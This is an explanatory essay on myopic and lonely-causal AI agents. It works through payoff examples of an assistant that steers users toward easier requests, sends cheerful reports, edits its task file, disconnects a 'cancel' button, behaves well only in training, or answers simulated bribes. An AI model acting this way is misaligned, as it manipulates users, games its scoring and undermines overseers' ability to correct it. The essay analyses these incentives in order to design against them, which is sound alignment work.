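In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent takes the long way, because its objective is calculated as if the person stays there whatever the agent does. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. By the same logic, an assistant designed this way would not steer its user towards an easy request but would carry out an easy request that the user made anyway.

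In this variant, the agent cares about all future scores without discounting, and only the user's later requests are marked as delicate. The default in case 1 is the plain answer, after which the user asks for a monthly plan. The plain answer is worth 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The steering answer is worth 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, because the agent gets no credit for the easier request that follows it. The agent therefore answers plainly.

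In cases 2 and 3, the agent influences the current request, which this cut doesn't cover, so it still asks the leading question and sends the cheerful reports. We could extend the cut to include changes to the current request and its withdrawal. The leading question in case 2 then gains nothing, because the agent's objective is calculated as if it still attempts the full forecast afterwards, which is worth 0.6. In case 3, the chance of withdrawal in the agent's objective stays at 30% whichever reports it sends, so honest reports are worth 0.63 and cheerful ones fall to 0.63 − 0.05 = 0.58.

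| Case | Cut covers later requests | Cut also covers changes to the current request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Easier later instructions | Plain answer, 1.4 against 1.3 | Same |
| 2. Narrowing the current instruction | Leading question, 1.0 against 0.6 | No gain from the question, 0.6 either way |
| 3. Preventing withdrawal | Cheerful reports, 0.76 against 0.63 | Honest reports, 0.63 against 0.58 |
| 4. By-product | Steering answer, 1.45 against 1.40 | Same |

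Unlike utility indifference, the wider cut gives the assistant no reason to advise the user to drop the job if the statements have gaps, because the objective uses the withdrawals that would have happened without this advice. But the assistant still has no reason to keep the "cancel" button working.

Case 4 doesn't change, since the steering answer has the higher score even when the next request stays the same.

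### Keeping the rest of the future

The main advantage over limits on time is that the agent can still prepare for later work. Suppose the assistant could attach a well-organised spreadsheet to its explanation of the overspending. The spreadsheet would make the reply longer than the user wanted, lowering its score from 0.9 to 0.8, but would raise the score of the monthly plan from 0.5 to 0.7. The total is 1.5 with the spreadsheet and 1.4 without it, so the agent attaches it, whereas an agent with per-step or per-instruction myopia would not.

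Limits on time also leave an agent indifferent to lasting damage. *Myopia Mythology* describes short-sighted agents that "would happily burn the planet for a short-term gain", and warns that a very intelligent one might look far enough ahead to take over the world but not to run it well. An agent that ignores only its influence on instructions still cares about damage that lowers its later scores. But an agent with a long horizon can also make long-term plans, including harmful ones that use channels the designers left open.

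### Finding the right path

The developers have to decide which effects to cut from the assistant's objective. If they cut every effect on the user's next message, the assistant loses its reason to ask which bank accounts to include, because the objective no longer counts how the question affects the reply. They should cut only the assistant's effects on what the user wants and keep its effects on what the user reveals. The assistant then still benefits from a question that uncovers an existing wish, but gains nothing from one that changes the wish.

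If the cut covers only the user's requests, the assistant can still gain by lowering their standards. Suppose it adds to its plain answer, "Hardly anyone keeps to a monthly plan." This lowers its present score to 0.85. The user still asks for the plan but expects less of it, and gives it 0.8 instead of 0.5. The total is 1.65, so the assistant adds the remark. The developers could mark the user's standards as delicate too. But good teaching can also raise the later score by changing the user, since someone who understands budgeting may get more out of the same plan. To prevent the remark without losing the teaching, the developers would have to separate the user's knowledge from their expectations.

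*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* lists related difficulties. Designers need a causal graph of the situation, but it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables. They must observe at least some of the delicate part, which is hard when it consists of beliefs. Deciding what counts as delicate is also an ethical choice.

Experiments can't generally measure the effect of an action along chosen causal paths over several steps. A user who has read the steering answer can't also make the request they would have made after reading the plain one. A simulator can combine the steering answer with that request, but the accuracy of the result depends on how realistic the simulated user is.

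The paper offers three ways to estimate what would have happened by default. Designers can simulate a policy they trust, which is the most principled option, apply a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or hold that part at its present value. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the agent regains the incentive.

A poor default can also make the agent less useful. Suppose the developers assume that the user will next ask for a list of subscriptions, which scores 1.0 with or without the spreadsheet. The assistant then has no reason to attach the spreadsheet, even if the user is about to ask for a plan.

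### Drift without an incentive

The paper tested its method in the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, with users' preferences as the delicate part. All three kinds of default reduced the change in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15% to the training time. The method had little effect on changes in users' loyalty, as intended, because the researchers thought it acceptable to win loyalty through good service.

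The experiment also tested context swapping, in which recommenders trade places between groups of users. Swapping slowed learning at first, so preferences changed less. It later made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences ended up changing more.

However, preferences kept drifting under every method, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they show users the same topics more often.

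Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate part is also what the paper calls stable, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. The paper compares this to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. People's political beliefs might be fairly stable, since many influences already compete to shape them. But if the articles a user finds most interesting also radicalise them, a recommender that only tries to show interesting articles will still radicalise the user.

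Case 4 is unstable in this sense because the answers that users like best also make their later requests easier. How often real conversations resemble Case 4 is an empirical question, though the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that users are not completely stable.

### Does partial agency survive?

Demski had long assumed that agents would tend to become full agents, since an agent that ignores a channel misses any gains available through it. Trying to engineer partial agency seemed to Demski like fighting an "immense pressure" and likely to fail. Demski was therefore puzzled that partial agency is so common. Training that doesn't account for a side channel can't penalize an agent for using it.

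In *Partial Agency*, Demski tentatively suggests that learning produces partial agency by default. A learner has to try similar things repeatedly and get feedback on each attempt, so credit tends to stay close to the attempt that earned it. Evolution similarly favours genes that reproduce more than their rivals, even when their spread harms the whole population. Demski knew of no learning set-up that rewards full agency, and later conjectured that none could teach an agent to take every available improvement. But Demski saw a reason to doubt this conjecture, since a system that can modify itself will often make itself more consistent.

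Hubinger replied that full agents may be simpler than partial ones, so training might find them first. He added that a far-sighted agent can appear myopic if it discounts the future or is deceptive. Demski agreed that full agents may be simpler but argued that if training penalises manipulation, manipulators should lose eventually, even if they are common for a while.

Shah was less optimistic, arguing that a model that can reason and wants to maximise some simple function of the world's history could work out what it was missing and start to use the channel it had ignored. Shah also expected that any partial agency we could train for would either handicap powerful systems too much or not work. Demski answered that the claim holds only while "the rules of the game remain intact", and that it doesn't solve the problem of models acquiring goals of their own.

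Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that a predictor might also reduce its present error by overwriting the stored answer that the training program compares with its prediction. Such a predictor would be myopic but would still change the world to fit its output. Hubinger thought a model was unlikely to learn such a complicated goal. Demski accepted the possibility and concluded that myopia may be a weaker condition than fitting beliefs to the world.

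The argument that partial agency arises by default seems strongest for models that predict fixed text. It is weaker for assistants, because methods such as CollabLLM are designed to reward a reply for what the user does next. Developers who use these methods would themselves have to remove the reward that comes through the user's later instructions. Demski also cautions that training that neither rewards nor penalizes influence through a channel doesn't necessarily produce an agent that is indifferent to that channel. Even with the path-specific objective, as with zero-discount training, an existing preference for easier requests could persist wherever two answers score equally well.

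## Can a short-sighted agent still act for the sake of its later selves?

An agent that values only its present reward may still give some of it up to benefit its successor, if it thinks its predecessor probably reasoned the same way. Whether it reasons this way depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose an action based on its goals and beliefs. Two agents with the same short-sighted goal can therefore treat a user's next request differently.

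### The button game

*Open Problems with Myopia* uses the button described earlier, which gives an agent +1 reward in this episode and gives the agent in the next episode −10. Xu and Hubinger want an agent that reliably presses it. They compare not pressing it to deceptive alignment, since in both cases the agent gives up reward now for more later.

Suppose every agent in a long chain runs the same program, and none can see what its predecessor did. Each agent's reward is then:

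| Predecessor's choice | Reward for pressing | Reward for refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed | −9 | −10 |
| Refrained | 1 | 0 |

Pressing is better by 1 in both rows. But agents that reason in the same way will probably reach the same conclusion, so this agent's predecessor probably made the same choice it does. The reward is −9 if both press and 0 if both refrain. An agent that accepts this reasoning expects to be 9 better off if it refrains, even though it doesn't care about its successor. Douglas Hofstadter called such reasoning "superrationality".

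Xu and Hubinger write that agents who accept this argument might "press the button". This is a slip, because the argument leads them not to press it. Xu and Hubinger reversed the game while drafting, and readers found similar slips elsewhere in the post.

The agents don't have to be perfect copies. Let q₁ be the chance that the predecessor pressed if this agent presses, and q₀ the chance that it pressed if this agent refrains. The two choices are then worth

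press: 1 − 10q₁

refrain: −10q₀

Refraining is better whenever q₁ − q₀ is more than 0.1, so the agent only needs to think that its own choice shifts the probability of its predecessor's choice by more than ten percentage points.

### Causal, evidential and updateless reasoning

The agent can't change what its predecessor did, so causal decision theory (CDT) recommends pressing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT counts only a choice's causal effect on the probabilities of outcomes, not what the choice "merely" gives evidence of. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts that evidence too, so it recommends refraining if the agents are similar enough.

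The standard example of this disagreement is Newcomb's problem. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only box B, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only box B get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only box B. CDT recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and taking box A as well always adds $1,000. *Timeless Decision Theory* describes the uncomfortable result that evidential theorists end up with more money. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality.

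Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to adopt before it learned anything about its situation, rather than choosing an action for that situation. In the button game, this policy is to refrain. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative, the agent considers what its decision procedure should output wherever something runs or predicts that procedure, and it also refrains.

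Functional decision theory (FDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) give different recommendations in a blackmail problem. An executive may face a scandal that would cost $150 million. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million if there is no scandal and the executive would pay, or if there is a scandal and the executive would refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. FDT recommends refusing, because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal and an executive who would refuse gets the letter only when there is a scandal.

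### Not knowing which step it is

A causal reasoner can also refrain if it is unsure which agent in the chain it is. Xu and Hubinger change the game so that pressing costs every agent after step 1,000 ten points. If an agent gives probability p to being one of those agents, pressing is worth

1 − 10p

and refraining is worth 0, so it refrains when p is above 0.1. At p = 0.05 it expects to gain 0.5 by pressing, and at p = 0.2 it expects to lose 1. No predecessor needs to reason in the same way, because the agent's own press causes the loss. Xu and Hubinger apply this to a model that can't tell whether it is in training or in real use. It may behave deceptively because one of those possibilities makes the deception worthwhile.

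In a second example, Alice and Bob play a game in which each can cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each cell gives Alice's reward first.

| | Bob: C | Bob: D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: C | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice: D | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

Alice does better by defecting if Bob cooperates, and equally well either way if Bob defects, so this is a weak version of the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions and rewards Alice as if she had done what Bob did. The expected rewards become:

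| | Bob: C | Bob: D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: C | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice: D | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

Alice now does better by cooperating, whatever Bob does. More generally, if the chance of a swap is s, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 − 3s on average and cooperating earns 1, so cooperation is better when s is above one third. Xu and Hubinger compare this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people would choose fair rules because they don't know what position they will hold.

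### Deferring to a past self

Xu and Hubinger adapt a third argument from a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. An agent has two buttons. STOP ends the game and gives the agent +1. DEFERENCE gives the agent -1 and the previous episode's agent +10. An agent that knows it exists would seem to do best by pressing STOP. But its past self may be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, and would let it exist only if it presses DEFERENCE.

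An agent that thinks it may be in such a simulation has an ordinary causal reason to defer. The past self could also predict the agent's choice by reasoning about it, without running a simulation. In that case, an agent that is certain it exists can't make its existence more likely by deferring, so both CDT and EDT recommend STOP if we ignore what its own successors might do. An updateless agent may still defer, because it chooses its policy as if it didn't yet know whether it would exist. It does so only if existing is worth more to it than the 1 point it loses by deferring. In Xu and Hubinger's application, a deployed model may continue to serve the values of earlier versions of itself because it suspects that it wouldn't otherwise have come to exist.

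| Argument | Does CDT accept it? | Does EDT? | Does updateless theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My predecessor probably chose as I do | No | Yes | Yes |
| I may be one of the agents who would suffer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The game may swap our actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I might not have existed unless I defer, though I know I exist | No | No | Yes |

### An assistant in a long series of requests

Suppose an assistant is answering one request in a long series from the same user, and cares only about the score for this response. As in case 1, a steering answer lowers the present score by 0.1 and raises the next one by 0.5. The previous answer has already made the current request easy or hard. If the assistant's decision to steer raises the probability that the previous answer also steered by r, then for an evidential reasoner steering is worth

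0.5r − 0.1

more than answering plainly. It steers when r is above 0.2, which is the same threshold as for the discount factor in case 1. Similarity to its predecessor has the same effect on this agent as weight on the future would have.

Unlike the agents in the button game, an assistant can read the request it is answering. If the user has just asked for the difficult monthly plan, steering now can't be evidence that the request is easy. An evidential assistant then loses 0.1 by steering and gains nothing, so it answers plainly. An updateless assistant chooses a policy for the whole series. If every answer steers, each response scores 0.5 more for the easier request and 0.1 less for the steering, a net gain of 0.4, so it steers even when the current request is hard.

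The evidential argument still applies to anything that affects the score but doesn't appear in the conversation. For example, an earlier answer may have lowered the user's expectations, and the assistant may have no record of it. The assistant's own willingness to lower expectations is then evidence that it is about to receive a generous score.

The argument also assumes that the previous answer came from something that reasons like the present assistant. But a different version may have answered last week, or the user may have asked for something easy for reasons of their own. The argument can also fail step by step, starting with the first assistant, which has no predecessor and so gains nothing by steering. If the second assistant knows its position and knows that the first had no reason to steer, it can infer little about the first one's choice from its own. The third can reason the same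 way about the second. Later assistants may not reason this way if they are unsure of their place in the series or follow an updateless decision theory. An assistant that answers from habit and never considers its predecessors won't steer on the basis of this argument.

### How language models reason about similar agents

Many current models accept the superrational argument when someone tells them that the other player is similar. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the other player 0. They told each model how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times.

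If the other player copies the model's choice with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above one half. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, these six defected almost every time. In their written reasoning, they focused mostly on their own points and rarely mentioned the players' combined welfare. They used superrational arguments more often as similarity rose.

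The other three models responded differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, reasoning that two identical players would both see that defection was better. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% but never at higher levels. GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose fairly randomly throughout.

These choices also depended on wording. When Kundu and colleagues described the players by how "different" they were, Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was zero. Cooperation also became harder with two other players instead of one. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when told that the similarity score came from dice rolls or coin tosses, which are unrelated to how another player reasons. A model that makes this mistake might also overestimate how much its own choice reveals about its predecessor's.

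More capable models seem to favour evidential answers more strongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports results on a set of problems like Newcomb's. Models agreed with EDT more often when they had a better understanding of the decision theories, and when they had more computation to think with. Mythos 5 explicitly considered FDT or a related theory in 102 transcripts. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12 it thought FDT agreed with CDT and not with EDT, and it followed FDT in 10, for example by refusing to pay in the blackmail problem. Anthropic infers that the trend may be towards FDT rather than EDT, but cautions that recognising a test may have influenced the model.

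Some questions in the set don't measure the model's own preference, as Emery Cooper noted in a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about an earlier Claude model. A model can reject a particular argument for EDT without favouring CDT. Including these questions probably makes agreement with EDT look lower than it is.

None of these tests involved a user whose next request could become easier, but they make it risky to assume that a capable model will reason causally by default. Reading the current request would remove an evidential reasoner's reason to steer the user, but it may not do so for a model whose reasoning resembles FDT.

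### What policy-gradient training teaches

Training may discourage models from acting for the sake of their later selves. In the button game, pressing earns 1 more than refraining whatever the predecessor did, so policy-gradient training with a zero discount reinforces pressing. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects such training to teach reward-seeking agents to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and to refuse counterfactual muggings. OpenAI describes a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Anthropic cites Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who similarly argues that reinforcement learning may favour CDT because many of its methods select actions that cause high reward.

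The commenter's prediction holds only if the model meets sufficiently similar situations during training and isn't hiding other goals to protect them from training. Selection between whole policies could also bring cooperation back, as Krueger and colleagues found with population-based training. The commenter was less confident that the prediction applies to behavior that comes from a model's uncertainty about which agent it is. A model that behaves well because it thinks it may be in a simulation will often do the same things that training rewards, so training does little to discourage this behavior.

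A model's answers to Newcomb-like problems may also poorly predict how it acts when pursuing reward. It can learn to argue for EDT from human writing and still learn from reinforcement to take whichever action brings immediate reward. To find out which tendency guides its actions, researchers would have to train a model on tasks where the two conflict and then test it on new ones.

### Distant incentives

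Someone outside the developer's training process might also offer the agent a reward. Mallen raised this possibility in the title of a February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that AIs that mainly want to do well by the standards of their training are often satisfied with little, so other people or AIs could easily get their help in exchange for a reward. They might even respond to "remote incentives" from someone who has never gained access to the AI project.

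Looking only at the present action doesn't fully protect an agent against such offers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that AIs that optimise the return on a single action might be just as useful as those that optimise a whole episode, and less likely to seize power. But it also considers future AIs that reward earlier ones retroactively, and a myopic AI that believes it is in a simulation. Whoever runs a simulation can reward the agent immediately.

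Suppose the assistant in case 1 assigns probability ε to being in a simulation that gives a bonus reward of R for steering. The bonus outweighs the lost 0.1 when εR is greater than 0.1. At a probability of one in a thousand, a bonus of just over 100 is enough, and someone who can promise any reward can compensate for any small probability. A goal with an upper limit is harder to exploit. If no response can be worth more than 1, the simulation can at most give 1 for steering and 0 for a plain answer, so the assistant steers only if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above about 9%. The argument also applies to a causal reasoner, because the agent's answer causes the reward within the simulation.

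### A deliberately "dumb" decision theory

Xu and Hubinger attribute most of these problems to agents being "too smart", and suggest a "dumb decision theory" as a remedy. An agent that follows it should meet five requirements:

1. It always defects against copies of itself, and it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
2. It always tries to cheat on acausal trades, which are deals between agents that reason about each other without interacting. It pretends to be an agent that keeps such deals and then breaks them, and it can't commit itself in advance.
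3. It never reasons about which of several agents it might be.
4. It never accepts a counterfactual mugging.
5. It never turns itself into an agent without these properties, and never creates one.

CDT meets the first, second and fourth requirements and might meet the third, but it fails the fifth. Suppose a causal agent expects to face Newcomb's predictor tomorrow. If it stays as it is, it will take both boxes and get $1,000. If it changes itself today into an agent that takes only one box, the predictor will notice and put $1 million in the opaque box. The change causes the larger payment, so a far-sighted causal agent makes it.

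This motive should be much weaker in an agent with per-step myopia, since tomorrow's million is worth nothing to it today. An agent with per-episode myopia could still have the motive if the prediction and the payment fall within one episode. Even then, a causal agent would have no reason to adopt a rule of cooperating with predecessors that had already acted, because the rule couldn't affect them, so it would still press the button. But the commenter who expected training to teach defection thought the fifth requirement hard to guarantee, since long-term values seem likely to prevail when a model reasons at length.

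The third requirement is also hard to meet. Another commenter pointed out that an agent can be sure of who it is and still be wrong, for example if it is certain that it lives in a simulation. To be safe, it would need to believe roughly that humans built it and that no other intelligence arranged those humans or their world. The commenter doubted that anyone could yet shape a model's beliefs so precisely. One proposal is to have the agent plan using only the world it considers most likely. The agent would then ignore a small chance of being in a simulation, but the problem would get worse if it thought a simulation was most likely.

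The second requirement seems a poor fit for an assistant, because developers would have to make it willing to pretend and hope that it never did so with the user. Openly refusing the deal would serve the same purpose.

Commenters disagreed about whether the approach is sensible. One felt "a sense of doom" at relying on AIs that are more capable than people in many ways and deliberately stupid in others. Another replied that such an agent need not be stupid by its own standards, since it would see agents that accept these deals as giving up reward for nothing. Lonely causal decision theory, which appeared later in 2021, builds this kind of restriction into the agent's model of cause and effect.

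### A short-sighted agent with a harmful goal

An agent that rejects all these arguments can still be dangerous if its present goal is harmful. Xu and Hubinger imagine a model whose only aim is to do well at stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training. This model could be perfectly myopic and perform well throughout training, yet still be unsafe. They think this goal is unlikely because it is more complicated than most things developers train for, and they don't expect a series of small improvements in training performance to lead to it.

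A mistaken belief can do similar damage. In another of their examples, an agent that wants to imitate people sees someone buy paperclips, infers that people like to acquire them, and turns the universe into paperclips.

An assistant might learn the goal of leaving the user believing, at the end of each exchange, that their problem is small. This goal is myopic because whether it is achieved depends only on the present response. In case 1, the steering answer achieves it better than the plain one, so the assistant steers the user even though it gives no weight to the next request and never considers its predecessors.

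## What does lonely causal decision theory rule out?

An agent that follows lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) plans as though its actions can't change other agents' decisions. It therefore has no motive to talk its user into making easier requests, even if it values the distant future. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed the theory in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) as a way to stop AI systems from deceiving people.

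Shimi and Hubinger saw no way to forbid deception directly, because nobody has a precise enough definition of it and because deceiving people can be easier than detecting deception. For example, a painting program may be able to plagiarise a picture more easily than its developers can detect the plagiarism. They therefore looked for a broader property that would exclude deception without defining it. Limiting the agent's time horizon seemed unsuitable, because a horizon that was too short would make the agent useless, one that was too long would leave room for deception, and nobody knows how to estimate the right length.

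### How the agent decides

An LCDT agent starts with a causal model of its situation and then takes four steps:

1. It finds every point in the model where an agent makes a decision, including its own later decisions.
2. It cuts the last link of every path from its present action to one of those decisions.
3. It gives each of those decisions fixed probabilities that don't depend on its present action.
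4. It chooses the action with the best expected result in the altered model, as a causal decision theorist would.

In case 1, one path in the model leads from the assistant's response to its next score:

response → text on the screen → user's decision → next request → next score

The agent removes the link between the text and the user's decision from its model. In the altered model, the text still appears on the screen but doesn't affect what the user asks for.

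To fill the gap, the agent averages the user's likely reactions over the answers it expected to give before it began deciding:

P*(request) = Σₐ π(a) P(request | a)

where π(a) is the prior probability that the agent gives answer a. Suppose it considered the plain and steering answers equally likely. It then assumes that the user is equally likely to ask for the difficult plan or the easy list, whichever answer it gives. The next score is worth 0.75 on average, so the totals are

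plain: 0.9 + 0.75 = 1.65

steering: 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.55

A different prior changes both totals by the same amount, so the plain answer's total is always 0.1 higher. An ordinary causal decision theorist that doesn't discount steers, because its total is 1.8 for steering and 1.4 for the plain answer.

The agent makes these cuts only while choosing. It can still know that users react to its answers, and it needs that knowledge to calculate the average.

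### Shimi and Hubinger's benchmark

Shimi and Hubinger tested LCDT on small decision problems drawn as causal diagrams, without training a model. In the simplest problem, a person takes one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the agent gets a point for taking the same action as the person. Nothing the agent does affects the person, so LCDT has no link to cut, and the agent picks the more likely action, as it would under causal decision theory (CDT).

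A repeated version of the game rewards the agent for failing on purpose. Suppose there are ten rounds, with 1 point for a match in each of the first nine and 100 points for a match in the last (the numbers are ours). The agent knows what the person will do in the first nine rounds. In the last round, the person copies the agent if it has failed to match every time and otherwise acts at random. An agent that matches the person nine times expects 9 + 50 = 59 points, and one that fails nine times gets 100, so both causal and evidential decision theory recommend failing.

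An LCDT agent assumes that it can't influence the person's last choice, so it expects each deliberate failure to lose it a point and gain it nothing. It therefore matches the person in all nine rounds, even though it gives the final 100 points full weight. A per-step myopic agent would also match the person, but only because it ignores those 100 points.

Another problem represents an agent that might behave well in training and badly afterwards. The agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer sees its action, or in use, where nobody does. Defecting in training earns 1 point and ends the game, while cooperating earns nothing and takes the agent to the next step. Defecting in use earns 4 points. Shimi and Hubinger want the agent to defect every time, so that its developers discover its bad behavior during training.

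With one step of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p expects

p + 4p(1 − p)

points. This is highest when p is 5/8, so the best plan includes cooperating three eighths of the time. (Shimi and Hubinger give one third as the usual answer for the probability of defecting, which seems to come from a standard puzzle with different payoffs.) An LCDT agent reasons that in training its action affects the score only through the overseer, who is an agent, so its choice there makes no difference. In use, defecting earns 4 points. It therefore always defects.

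A commenter pointed out that LCDT doesn't protect an agent from the kind of simulated bonus described in the previous section. A simple program could award the bonus, and since the program isn't an agent, LCDT doesn't cut the link to it.

Shimi and Hubinger also considered a weaker rule, LCDT[N], which lets the agent's influence pass through N decisions before cutting it off. LCDT[0] is LCDT, and the rule becomes CDT as N grows. Even N = 1 loses the benefit, because the agent again fails the early rounds of the imitation game and no longer always defects in training. For an assistant, the one permitted decision could be the user's next request, which would be all the influence it needs to steer the user.

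Another variant cuts the links between all agents instead of only those from the agent's own action, so the agent can't understand how people respond to one another. Two further variants assume that other agents will do whatever hurts the agent most, which Shimi and Hubinger thought would make the agent too paranoid to be productive.

### The four cases

Suppose a fixed program assigns the scores, the causal model marks the user as an agent, and the assistant adds up all future scores without discounting. Suppose also that the assistant initially thought it was as likely to influence the user as not.

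| Case | Causal decision theory | LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Easier later instructions | Steering answer, 1.8 against 1.4 | Plain answer, 1.65 against 1.55 |
| 2. Narrowing the current instruction | Leading question, 1.0 against 0.6 | No gain from the question |
| 3. Preventing withdrawal | Cheerful reports, 0.76 against 0.63 | Honest reports, 0.72 against 0.67 |
| 4. By-product | Steering answer, 1.95 against 1.40 | Steering answer, 1.70 against 1.65 |

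In case 3, the assistant puts the chance of withdrawal at 20%, halfway between 10% and 30%, whichever reports it sends, so cheerful reports gain it nothing and lose it 0.05. In case 4, the steering answer still has the higher present score, so the assistant gives it.

In case 2, the assistant assumes the user is as likely to settle for a single total without the leading question as with it. Unfortunately, the same reasoning applies to honest questions. An assistant that doesn't know which bank accounts to include assumes the user is as likely to name them unprompted as when asked, so it guesses, even though asking would raise its real expected score from 0.6 to 0.9.

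A path-specific objective can avoid this loss if its designers keep the assistant's influence on what the user reveals. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* traces its general idea to Taylor, who in 2016 proposed agents that ignore the effects their actions have through a chosen channel. LCDT instead cuts every effect on an agent's decision, whether harmful or useful.

### When the user is also the judge

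Case 4 survives only because a program gives the score. If the user rates each answer, the rating is also an agent's decision, so the assistant cuts the first link in this path:

response → user's rating → score

Every response now has the same expected score, whether it is a careful explanation, flattery or a blank page, so the assistant loses its motive to answer well along with its motive to flatter the user.

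Shimi and Hubinger accept that this makes the agent less capable. They say an LCDT agent can't even ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't think asking will make any difference. In the comments, Koen Holtman, who had worked on related designs, pointed out that the agent would ignore any reward a person gave it, so a random policy would look as good to it as any other. Holtman expected LCDT to work better when a sensor provides the reward and the people nearby are bystanders. The agent would then pursue the reward without a motive to manipulate the bystanders.

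The same indifference arises with goals that don't involve ratings. An assistant whose goal is for its user to save money sees no benefit in giving good advice, because saving depends on the user's decisions. Likewise, a tutor whose goal is for a pupil to choose the right method in an exam sees no benefit in teaching.

Shimi and Hubinger's diagrams show the agent's own goal, which can differ from what training rewards. Developers could therefore still train an assistant on users' ratings if it came to pursue a different goal, such as making its table closely match the bank's records. But the theory doesn't provide a method for producing that goal.

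### Changing the record instead of the user

LCDT leaves an assistant free to change an instruction after the user has given it. Suppose the assistant in case 2 keeps a task file, and a program scores its work against the instruction in that file. The user asked for a forecast in every category, but the assistant can edit the file to ask for a single total:

response → task file → score

This path doesn't pass through anyone's decision, so LCDT doesn't remove it. Editing the file and delivering a total scores 1.0, while attempting the forecast scores 0.6. The user hasn't changed their mind and gets less than they asked for.

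Case 3 has a similar loophole. The assistant believes there is a 20% chance that the user will press "cancel" and that its reports can't change this. If the assistant disconnects the button, pressing it has no effect, and the expected score rises from 0.72 to 0.90. The assistant therefore has a motive to disconnect the button, even though it has none to talk the user out of cancelling.

Joe Collman described the general problem in the comments on Shimi and Hubinger's post. Suppose you are about to press button A or button B, and an agent swaps the wires behind them. The agent has changed what each button does without influencing which one you press. An agent that can predict people's decisions could bring about many results this way. For instance, an assistant could set up a rule that turns any request for a monthly plan into a request for a list of subscriptions.

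Shimi replied that an LCDT agent would do such tampering openly, because it believes its actions can't affect an observer's decisions. Collman agreed that the agent would not try to hide the tampering, but added that it would have no reason to reveal it either. Developers can correct only the tampering they notice, so any they miss will remain.

An ordinary causal agent has the same motive to edit the file, but it can also get an easier task by persuading the user. An LCDT agent expects no benefit from persuasion, so it may be more likely to edit the file.

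Developers could score the work against a copy of the user's message that the assistant can't edit. They could also use a path-specific objective and mark the task file and the cancel button as delicate. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* describes a similar case, in which the delicate part is the physical system that calculates an agent's reward. Penalizing the agent for altering this system may not work, because the altered system might no longer apply the penalty.

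### Finding the agents

LCDT protects users only if the causal model marks them as agents. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that LCDT allows the agent to deceive a person whom the model represents as a mechanism with no agents among its parts. A commenter imagined such an agent reasoning that it could never influence an agent, but that certain inputs to some biological neural networks produce useful results.

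Shimi and Hubinger suggest that language models may mark agents by default, because human writing is full of references to them. An LCDT agent could also learn to copy how people use the concept of an agent, which would be cautious because people tend to see agents where there are none. Holtman thought even imperfect marking would suppress some manipulation. But in a learned model, a single variable might describe both the people in a factory and its conveyor belts, so someone would have to separate them before the agents could be marked.

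*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent more formally, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can choose to go left or right. A quarter of the time it slips and goes the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If an experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts choosing left, so it is an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adjust if the pipe became wider.

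They turn this test into a procedure that changes how parts of a system work and records which decisions change in response. They prove that it finds the right agents under five assumptions. One is that agents always respond in the best possible way, which people don't. Another is that experimenters can make any part of the system depend on its causes in any way they choose, which no developer could do to a user's life.

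Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where we draw its boundary. If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, the existing thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a trained policy as an agent after training ends, but they do count the training process.

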